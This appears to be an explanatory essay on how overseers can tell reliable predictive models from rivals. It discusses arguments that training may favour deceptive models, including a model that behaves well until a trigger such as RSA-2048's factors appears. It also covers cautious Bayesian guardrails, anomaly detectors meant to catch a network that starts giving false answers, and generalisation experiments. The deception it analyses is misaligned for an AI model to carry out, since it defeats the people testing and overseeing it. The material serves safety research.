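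Christiano sees two dangers in this. An agent that aims at good predictions on questions people can check may do badly on the questions they care about most. An agent with some unrelated aim may do something catastrophic once nobody can check it. He says it is unclear how serious these problems are in practice, but thinks there is a reasonable chance they will matter. He makes the argument mainly about random programs and expects it to carry over to neural networks. His remedy is a prior good enough that no agent inside a hypothesis could predictably improve on it.

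Evan Hubinger has given a simpler argument for the same worry. He compares two programs that plan in the same way and differ only in their goals. The deceptive program will behave well in training with nearly any goal, so its goal can be very short. The honest program has to contain a full statement of what the developers want. If that statement takes 500 bits and the deceptive goal takes 10, a prior based on description length favours deception by 490 bits. The argument seems weaker for a pure predictor, because "predict accurately" is also a short goal.

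### Looking for cases where the rivals disagree

When two models disagree, a few observations can tell them apart, as five balloon readings did for the two translations of the humidity number. An overseer who has both models can run them on thousands of imaginary days, which takes very little compute, and then send someone to observe the weather only where the models disagree most.

Usually, though, the overseer has only M and has to guess where a rival would differ. Some disagreements concern the future, as with the emeralds, and others concern facts that nobody can observe. A disagreement can also be too dangerous to test, such as one about whether an action would cause a disaster.

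A rival can differ from M only on inputs that testers can't produce. Hubinger's example uses the unpublished prime factors of RSA-2048. A program could behave exactly like M until its input contains those factors. The program can check them with one multiplication, but the testers would have to find them first. Every test they can run therefore gives zero bits of evidence for M over this rival.

### Keeping every plausible model

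An overseer who can't tell which rival is right can keep them all and avoid any action one of them considers too dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out when this is safe. They imagine a committee of wise people who each have a theory that fits the data, and one of them is right. A majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority. The highest probability of harm any member gives is at least as high as the right member's, so it is a safe upper limit on the true probability.

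In practice, candidate theories aren't equally plausible, so we use the posterior to determine which ones to keep considering. Formally, each theory $\tau$ assigns probabilities to observations and to harm, which can be any yes-or-no event. A true theory $\tau^*$ generates the data.

The easier result is for independent observations. It assumes that the candidates form a finite or countable list, that $\tau^*$ is on it with a prior above zero, and that no two candidates give the observations the same probabilities. The posterior of $\tau^*$ then tends to 1. For any proposed action, let the cautious theory be the one with the highest value of

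$$P(\tau\mid D)\times P(\text{harm}\mid\tau).$$

After enough observations, the cautious theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true one. Once the true theory $\tau^*$ has the highest posterior, another theory can match or beat its product of posterior and harm probability only by giving harm a higher probability. The theorem doesn't establish how many observations are enough, and it assumes that no rival theory has the same likelihood as $\tau^*$.

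Observations are rarely independent. A model's predictions might change on a certain date, and an AI system's actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues therefore use a weaker, earlier result by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of $\tau^*$ never falls below $\delta$ times its prior.

For example, a true theory with a prior of 0.01 has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a posterior of 0.0005. To see why, let $W_t$ be 1 divided by the posterior of $\tau^*$ after $t$ observations. If the next observation is $z$, Bayes' theorem multiplies $W_t$ by $\bar P_t(z)/P_{\tau^*}(z)$, where $\bar P_t(z)$ is the average probability that the candidates give to $z$, weighted by their posteriors. Since $z$ really occurs with probability $P_{\tau^*}(z)$, the expected value of the next $W$ is

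$$\sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\;W_t\,\frac{\bar P_t(z)}{P_{\tau^*}(z)}=W_t\sum_z\bar P_t(z)\le W_t,$$

where $z$ runs over the observations that are possible under $\tau^*$. So $W$ never rises on average.

A prior of 0.01 means that $W$ starts at 100, and a posterior of 0.0005 corresponds to a $W$ of 2,000. Think of $W$ as the price of a share that somebody buys at 100 and sells if it ever reaches 2,000. If the chance of reaching 2,000 were above 5%, the buyer would collect more than 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 on average from those sales alone, and so would expect a profit. But the buyer can't expect a profit if the price never rises on average. The chance that $W$ ever reaches 2,000 is therefore at most 5%, however long the buyer waits.

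The bound can't be made much tighter. In one example by Bengio and colleagues, the true theory assigns the first observation a low probability, while its only rival assigns it a probability of 1. If the low probability is 5% and the observation occurs, the posterior of the true theory falls from 0.01 to about 0.0005. It then stays there forever, because the two theories assign the same probability to every later observation.

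To turn this into a limit on harm, they rank the theories by posterior. They keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all the theories above it. Suppose there are four:

| Theory | Posterior | Share of the running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 2% |
| C | 9% | 9% | 40% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 90% |

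The probability of harm averaged over all four theories is 5.7%. With α = 0.05, the overseer keeps A, B and C, and the limit is 40%. With α = 0.005, the overseer also keeps D, and the limit rises to 90%. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ that theory always stays in the set and the limit holds.

The overseer therefore has to know how low the true theory's prior might be. For a prior of 0.01 and a 5% risk of failure, α has to be below 0.0005. If the true theory takes a thousand bits to write down, α has to be below $2^{-1000}$. With α that small, the set may contain a theory that predicts disaster from almost any action.

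This method can handle some rival theories that no record could separate. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs and another describes when an instrument records harm. Both assign the same probability to every observation while the instrument works. If it ever fails, the data will favour the second theory, because all the data come from the instrument. Bengio and colleagues note that, with a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set until the instrument fails. If tampering with the instrument counts as harm under the first theory, a system that obeys the limit can refuse the first act of tampering.

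### The exploding bandit

They tested the method in a simple simulated game. An agent chooses among ten levers for up to 25 turns. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of its features that also appear in a hidden list. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible lists, and the agent starts by giving them equal probability. If a single reward goes above a certain threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so levers with higher average rewards are also more dangerous.

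A guardrail forbids any lever whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a chosen limit. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail that used the true list almost eliminated explosions when the limit was low. With a limit of 10%, it allowed many; a 10% risk on each of 25 turns adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion. A guardrail that averaged over the posterior also prevented explosions at low limits but allowed them often at higher limits.

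The cautious guardrail's behavior depended strongly on α. When α was near 1, it rejected few levers and explosions were common. It rejected almost every lever when α was near 0, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging. The guardrail for independent data was also very conservative, and its assumptions were false in this game.

With a prior of 1 in 1,024, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee when α is above 0.001. The intermediate values of α therefore had no useful guarantee. For levers with a true risk of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when α was large.

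This game had about a thousand candidates, so a computer could calculate every posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues list what is missing for real systems, including ways to estimate posteriors over enormous sets of theories, find the cautious theory quickly, and limit overcaution. They suggest that neural networks could estimate the posteriors. The agent might then learn to propose actions whose danger those networks underestimate.

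### Asking for help when models disagree

The learner by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda applies the same caution to imitating a human demonstrator. It watches the demonstrator and keeps a set of plausible models of what they would do. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model gives 70% to left and 30% to right, and another gives 50% to each, the learner goes left 50% of the time, right 30% of the time, and asks the other 20%.

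Cohen presented the work in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the aim its developers trained it for. The theorem limits how likely an event can be with the learner in charge if it would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The learner's requests for help also become rare. The proof assumes that the true model of the demonstrator has a prior probability above zero.

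Christiano worried about the number of requests. In his example there are N equally probable models, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong models recommend the same disaster. On each of the others, a different wrong model recommends against the right action. One model therefore disagrees with all the rest on every decision, so the learner can't tell which decision is the dangerous one and has to ask every time. It makes N requests, where N is 1 divided by the correct model's prior. Christiano thought this prior was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

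Cohen found this arrangement "pretty preposterous" for the real world. At first, many wrong models would fail on the same observation, so each answer would eliminate a large share of them. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested a procedure that builds on this for yes-or-no actions and models that make definite predictions. Let $h$ be the lowest prior the correct model could have, and $b$ the highest total prior of the malicious ones. The learner acts when the surviving models on one side outweigh those on the other by more than $b$, or when they all agree, and otherwise it asks. The number of requests is then roughly

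$$\log_2\frac1b+\frac bh.$$

While the surviving models' total weight is much more than $b$, the learner asks only when they are split almost evenly, so each answer removes about half of their weight. After that, each answer removes at least one model with weight at least $h$. With $h=2^{-30}$ and $b=2^{-20}$, the learner needs about 1,040 requests instead of a billion.

Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for people who always act predictably. But he thought there was a significant chance that $b/h$, the prior odds of the malicious models against the correct one, is $2^{100}$ or more, in which case the learner would never stop asking. The ratio depends on training's prior, so the same worry applies to it.

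### Whether many test environments are enough

Hubinger liked that the cautious learner keeps many models and acts only when they agree, but ordinary training returns a single network, which he saw as another obstacle. Kosoy suggested training several networks from random starting points. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they might not include the rival models that matter.

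In the same discussion, Kosoy proposed training one network to know when to abstain. Developers would generate a huge number of artificial environments from a broad prior and reward the network for predicting them. If $q_i$ is the true probability of outcome $i$ and $p_i$ is the network's, the reward for a prediction is

$$1-(1-m)\max_i\frac{p_i+\varepsilon}{q_i+\varepsilon},$$

where $m$ and ε are small numbers. The reward for abstaining is zero. With $m=0.1$ and a negligible ε, a perfect forecast earns 0.1, while giving 80% to something with a true probability of 40% earns −0.8. The network should therefore answer only when it is very sure. Kosoy said the formula was probably not quite right, but she thought something like it might work.

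She argued that if the network makes almost no mistakes across these environments, it is very unlikely to make any in the real world, provided the real world is among the candidates, an assumption called realizability. Hubinger called realizability "cold comfort" because even if the correct model exists in the space of possible networks, training can still return a deceptive one that is easier to find. The deceptive network would detect when testing was over, because any model with useful access to the real world can check what year it is or whether anyone has factored RSA-2048.

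Hubinger and Kosoy meant different things by realizability. Hubinger meant only that the correct model has a prior above zero. Kosoy meant that the real environment is effectively another draw from the distribution that generated the tests, so the network cannot tell them apart. The network would train purely on artificial data. Hubinger accepted that the difficulty then lies in the assumption, but he seriously doubted that the assumption could hold in practice, because he expected any competitive system to need real-world data.

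Kosoy seems right about the mathematics, but her guarantee gets weaker as the prior probability of the real environment falls. If the network fails in a fraction $r$ of environments drawn from the prior, and the real environment has prior probability $w$, the chance of failure in the real one can be as high as $r/w$. Suppose $w$ is one in a million and the overseer will accept a 1% risk. Then $r$ has to be below one in a hundred million, and the overseer needs about 300 million tests without a failure to establish that with 95% confidence. If $w$ is $2^{-1000}$, no feasible number of tests is enough.

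### Checking whether a prediction has the usual cause

Two models that have made the same predictions may have computed them differently. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses this difference. The overseer first identifies the mechanism in the network that produced its past successes, then checks whether the same mechanism is producing a new prediction.

ARC explains the idea with the diamond in the vault. In the trusted data, a network predicts that the cameras will keep showing a diamond. This is a very specific pattern of millions of pixels, consistent across cameras and over time, and it should be explainable in terms of the network's weights and inputs. If the network simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

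Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The network predicts the same picture, but the old explanation no longer applies. The picture now stays the same because the robber copied the diamond well. Even an atom-for-atom replica would be an anomaly. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a very large disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement.

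Let $f(x)$ be a measure of the network's output, such as whether it predicts a visible diamond, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average on the trusted data. For a new input $x^*$, the overseer asks how much of $f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in the trusted data. A network may process an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way, or a strange-looking one in the usual way.

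ARC hopes that this would also catch the network that pursues paperclips. On the trusted data, the network's outputs vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to report them accurately stays fixed. When it starts to give false answers, its outputs change because its strategy changes. If the detector flags this change, developers could shut the network down and retrain it on that case. But a more general explanation, that the network always chooses the output that leads to the most paperclips, fits both periods. Whether the detector raises an alarm therefore depends on how detailed an explanation it uses.

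An anomaly doesn't show that a prediction is wrong. The detector would flag a rain forecaster that correctly accounts for mountain slopes for the first time. It can also miss a wrong prediction if the usual mechanism was wrong all along. If the forecaster has only ever used season and wind direction, it will use them on the mountain too, and the detector won't flag it. The detector would also miss a reporter that has always imitated human conclusions.

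The main difficulty is that nobody has an adequate definition of "explanation" for a large network. ARC was working on one in 2022, but said in its post that there was a good chance that finding the explanations would prove impossible. ARC has more recently described a somewhat different approach, in which it hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model and use that structure to improve an estimate of how the model will behave.

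Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, tested detectors that work without an explanation of the network's behavior and measure only how unusual its activations or related quantities are. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions on subjects such as arithmetic, capital cities and populations. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names such as Bob. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with other names of both kinds.

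Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. One of the better detectors averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, but it used unlabelled test cases, which gave it an advantage over a detector that has to flag the first anomaly that occurs. Detectors that didn't use those cases did modestly worse. On subjects other than arithmetic, the average scores for Llama were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance. No detector worked for every model and task.

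The most relevant cases are those where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, because nobody could tell them apart by their outputs. On these cases, the same detector averaged 0.926 for Mistral and 0.806 for Llama, so activations can reveal a difference that the answers don't. But some of that difference may come from the names. When Johnston and colleagues used only one name of each kind, detection was easier on most tasks, probably because the detectors were responding to the name itself.

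They conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better tests. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the anomaly scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the overseer is willing to investigate 1% of normal cases. A detector with an AUROC of 0.936 would then catch about 43% of the anomalous cases, and one with 0.791 about 12%.

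## Experiments on models that predict well

The rivals described so far were mostly imaginary, but researchers have also trained real networks that have nearly the same predictive record and behave differently on other inputs. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that we should expect this, because two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in different ways, and so generalise differently.

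### Storms stronger than any in training

The most controlled experiment is in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the training data. The researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the whole atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to forecast several days. They trained versions on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2015, leaving out different storms each time, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms and below 970 hectopascals (hPa) in the Category 5 storms in their data.

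| What training left out | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though the storms came out somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% of the data, but no strong tropical storms | About the same |
| All tropical storms of Category 3 to 5, also 25% of the data | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in one ocean (the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic) | Every storm tested in that ocean strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

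The versions in the first three rows forecast ordinary weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and even the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well. They differed on how strong the Category 5 storms would become. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from the first two versions reached Category 5. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Nothing in the output indicated that these forecasts were unreliable. The version with random gaps shows that a smaller training set was not the cause of the error.

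An overseer can tell the versions apart only where their forecasts differ, but where they do, one strong storm can be enough. Suppose one version forecasts a pressure of 968 hPa, another forecasts 982, and the pressure falls to 960. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5 hPa, this favours the first version by 12 bits, or about 4,400 to 1. The overseer gets this evidence only after the storm has arrived.

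These results show that how well a model predicts new kinds of cases depends on how the cases are new. FourCastNet could forecast strong tropical storms in an ocean where its training data had none, as long as the data included them in another ocean. It couldn't extrapolate from weak tropical storms to strong ones. The training data always included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help. Sun and colleagues think this is because tropical cyclones get their energy from rising moist air, while the other storms depend on temperature contrasts between air masses. In a later article, they say that other AI weather models show similar transfer between regions for extreme rainfall.

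The experiment also gives some evidence about whether the model describes the world correctly. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds of a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV,$$

where $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ is the distance from the centre, $V$ is the speed of the wind around it, $g$ is gravity, and $f$ depends on the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is the outward push on the rotating air. The storms in the training data obey this equation. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the full version broke it, and the version without strong storms was not noticeably worse. So the full version could forecast a storm's pressure fairly well and still pair it with winds that don't fit.

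The researchers trained only one kind of network because each version took about a week on four specialised processors. They expect that other current AI weather models also fail to extrapolate, but they call this speculation.

Studies of other weather models have had mixed results. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the AI model Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models at forecasting storm tracks overall, but did worse on rare tracks with sudden turns. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reports the result in its title and notes that record-breaking events are too rare to affect average scores much.

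*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained partly on a global database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as accurate as those leading operational models made a day or more later. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three recent AI models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use improved on the main European physics-based system by a larger proportion near cyclones than over the whole globe. These are good results, but the tests didn't withhold strong storms from training, so they don't contradict Sun and colleagues.

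### Taxi routes through Manhattan

An earlier experiment shows that a small change to a familiar task can ruin a network's performance. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned Manhattan taxi trips into lists of directions, each with an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "east". They trained one network on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks.

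On new pairs of origin and destination, between 96% and 99% of the three networks' routes were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers also trained a simple probe to read the taxi's current intersection from a network's activations, and it was correct more than 90% of the time.

They then added detours. At each move, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal move that left a valid way to the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

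| Training data | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The drop at 1% is large given how few trips had detours. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, only about a third of trips include one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make the first network fail. The network trained on random walks did much better, probably because its training data already included many indirect routes.

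Checking whether each move is legal can miss such problems. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A program that tracks the board perfectly always makes a legal move. Since the two programs are almost equally likely to make a legal move, seeing one provides almost no evidence about which program made it.

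The researchers propose two stricter tests. In the first, the network should accept the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. In the second, two routes lead to different situations, and the network should recognise the continuations that are legal after only one of them. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on the first test and 0.20 on the second, where 1 is perfect. The random-walk network scored 0.50 and 1.00. The map the researchers drew from the random-walk network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the networks were very far from having learned the street map.

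Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and came to a different view. They found an activation pattern for nearly every intersection, and 99.4% of these patterns encoded exactly the right set of legal moves. They also changed the network's encoded position to one next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move then completed the trip from the new position in at least one trial. So the network uses these patterns to choose its moves. To test the streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, fed in a move, and checked which pattern grew most. The pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%.

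If the map is this good, something else must explain the errors. The network stores about 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its activations. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger than the correct one, and the network may choose a move that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the strange map, where trips typically started 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal moves much less likely.

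The score on continuations may mislead for a similar reason. Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection. The network had encoded the right intersection after both routes in every pair, including 94 pairs that failed the test.

This is good evidence that the random-walk network's internal states describe Manhattan correctly, even though it makes mistakes on unfamiliar trips. The overseer therefore can't conclude that a network has a bad map because it performs badly on new cases, or expect it to perform well on them because its map is good. But Beckmann and colleagues' main analysis covers only the network that handled detours best. The network trained on shortest routes failed after far fewer detours and may have a much poorer map.

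*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also changes the test, using trips that need no longer-range planning than those in training, so that errors are more likely to reflect the model's map than its planning. The paper reports large gains from networks with more layers.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a good test because astronomers could predict it before they could explain it. Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse, and Newton later derived the ellipses from his law of gravitation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns that law.

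They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions for solar systems that were not in the training data. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than that of a rule that predicts each planet will stay where it is. If we model each predictor's errors with the normal distribution that fits them best, each coordinate gives about 6.3 bits of evidence for the network over that rule.

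To test for Newton's law, they trained the network further on a few examples of the force on each planet. A network that already represented masses and distances should learn this quickly, since

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. The network saw the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions at the other points were poor. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance at all.

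As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar examples. The same formula search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible. They concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for different tasks instead of a single law. The network doesn't necessarily use the strange formulas, since the search returns some formula even for inaccurate predictions. But the experiment does show that the network predicted orbits very well and still did poorly on a new question about the same planets.

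They also gave three language models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them. Most of the models' force predictions for the other times were poor, but the models weren't told that the numbers were forces.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random initial code. Neighbouring positions therefore began with unrelated codes, and the network had to learn which were close together. It learned this only roughly, which makes it hard to calculate distances and therefore forces. Liu and colleagues instead supplied positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also simplified the task by using only one time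 interval between positions.

These changes improved the predictions, but what the network represented depended on how many past positions it could use. With the last 100 positions, a probe could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it could read off the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). This is because a network with two positions can continue the straight line through them but must then correct for gravity, and the correction is roughly proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

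The network that used 100 positions predicted better. An overseer who compared the two networks by likelihood would therefore prefer it, even though it represented the force less accurately. Its internal states still represented the shape of the orbit accurately, because the planets in these simulations follow ellipses.

The difference could matter in new conditions. If a second heavy star entered the system, the planet would no longer follow an ellipse, but Newton's law would still apply. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network that computes forces would predict such cases better, but they didn't test this. They also point out that a probe can detect only the features researchers think to look for.

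### Boards recovered from lists of moves

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce an internal model comes from Othello, a two-player game played with discs on a 64-square board. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves, without giving them the board as input. A probe could still recover much of the board's state from the networks' activations.

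A probe's success depends on how the researcher describes the board. Vafa and colleagues note in the orbits paper that later researchers got different results when they described the squares according to whose turn it was instead of using fixed colours. A probe can't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. To learn that, researchers have to change the network's internal state and see whether the output changes, as Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas did with the taxi's position.

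The training data mattered here too. Vafa and colleagues applied their two stricter tests to two of Li's networks. The one trained on synthetic games did well and the one trained on championship games did poorly, although the usual tests had shown little difference between them. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the synthetic-game network still played almost perfectly legal games, while the championship-game network failed immediately. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games cover far fewer positions than the synthetic ones.

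The orbits paper also tests networks trained on 20 million Othello games. More than 99% of their preferred moves were legal. The researchers then trained networks to output the whole board. The output boards often had some squares wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. As in the Connect Four example, an overseer who checks only the next move can't tell the wrong board from the right one.

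Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar activation patterns. They see this as a benefit because when the network mistakes one intersection for another, its next move is usually still legal, though an overseer who wanted to know where the taxi was would then get the wrong answer.

Learning to predict moves did teach the Othello networks a good deal about the board. In one test, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to classify whether a board had more black or white discs. One that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. This supports the view that its internal states accurately represented many features of the board, and shows some transfer to a new question.

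### Must a general agent have a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (2025) supports the same view with a proof that any sufficiently capable and general goal-directed agent must have learned a model of its environment. An agent's choices depend on its internal activations, so the model must be encoded there.

An agent's choices can reveal its world model. Suppose a lever works 70% of the time, and an agent will pull it 100 times. Before it starts, the agent can choose one of two goals: that the lever works more than $k$ times, or that it works at most $k$ times. A capable agent will choose the first goal when $k$ is 60 and the second when $k$ is 80. An overseer can vary $k$, find where the choice changes, and use that point to estimate the 70% without inspecting the agent's internals.

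The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent performs well across a wide range of goals that take many steps. A rain forecaster has no goals, so it doesn't meet this condition, however accurate its forecasts are. The taxi network trained on shortest routes comes closer, but it succeeds only while nobody diverts it. The original result also assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment and doesn't choose its actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random.

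The theorem gives an overseer reason to conclude that a general agent's internal states carry correct information about how its environment responds to its actions. It doesn't provide a way to translate those states into human terms, and it doesn't cover facts that make no difference to any of the agent's goals.

### Records that contain the answers

In all these experiments the overseer at least knows that the record is real. This can be hard to establish for language models that forecast world events. Waiting for new events takes time, so developers often run a backtest, in which the model "forecasts" events that have already happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information from after the forecast date can get into such tests in many ways, a problem they call temporal leakage. For example, the model's training data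 might include a news report of the result, or a search tool might return a page updated later.

Leakage makes the observations more probable without making the model any better at forecasting. Suppose a model guesses at random, but the answers to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions have leaked. It gets those 80 right and about half of the other 20, or about 90 in total. An overseer who compares the hypothesis "90% accurate" with a coin-tosser, as in the rain example, finds 53 bits of evidence for accuracy. But a coin-tosser with this much leakage also has a 90% chance of being right on a randomly chosen question. If the overseer can't tell which questions leaked, the record is equally probable whether the model is 90% accurate or a coin-tosser with leaked answers, so the overseer can only use priors to choose between the two.

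If the overseer gives leakage on this scale a prior of one in a hundred and genuine 90% accuracy a prior of one in a thousand, the posterior favours leakage by ten to one. The overseer could get evidence on whether leaked training data is the cause by separately scoring questions about events after the model's training ended. If so, the model would do much worse on those questions.

Smaller leaks are harder to notice. If the answers to a third of the questions have leaked, a forecaster that is right 85% of the time will appear right 90% of the time. Leakage therefore undermines even the most modest conclusion, that the model predicts well on cases like past ones.

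Paleka and colleagues also question how well performance on an evaluation carries over to real forecasting, even without leakage. For instance, test questions may be easier than the ones people need answered. An overseer can choose questions that matter for the decision at hand. The overseer can also rule out leaked answers by recording the model's forecasts before the events happen, though collecting a hundred-day record this way takes a hundred days.
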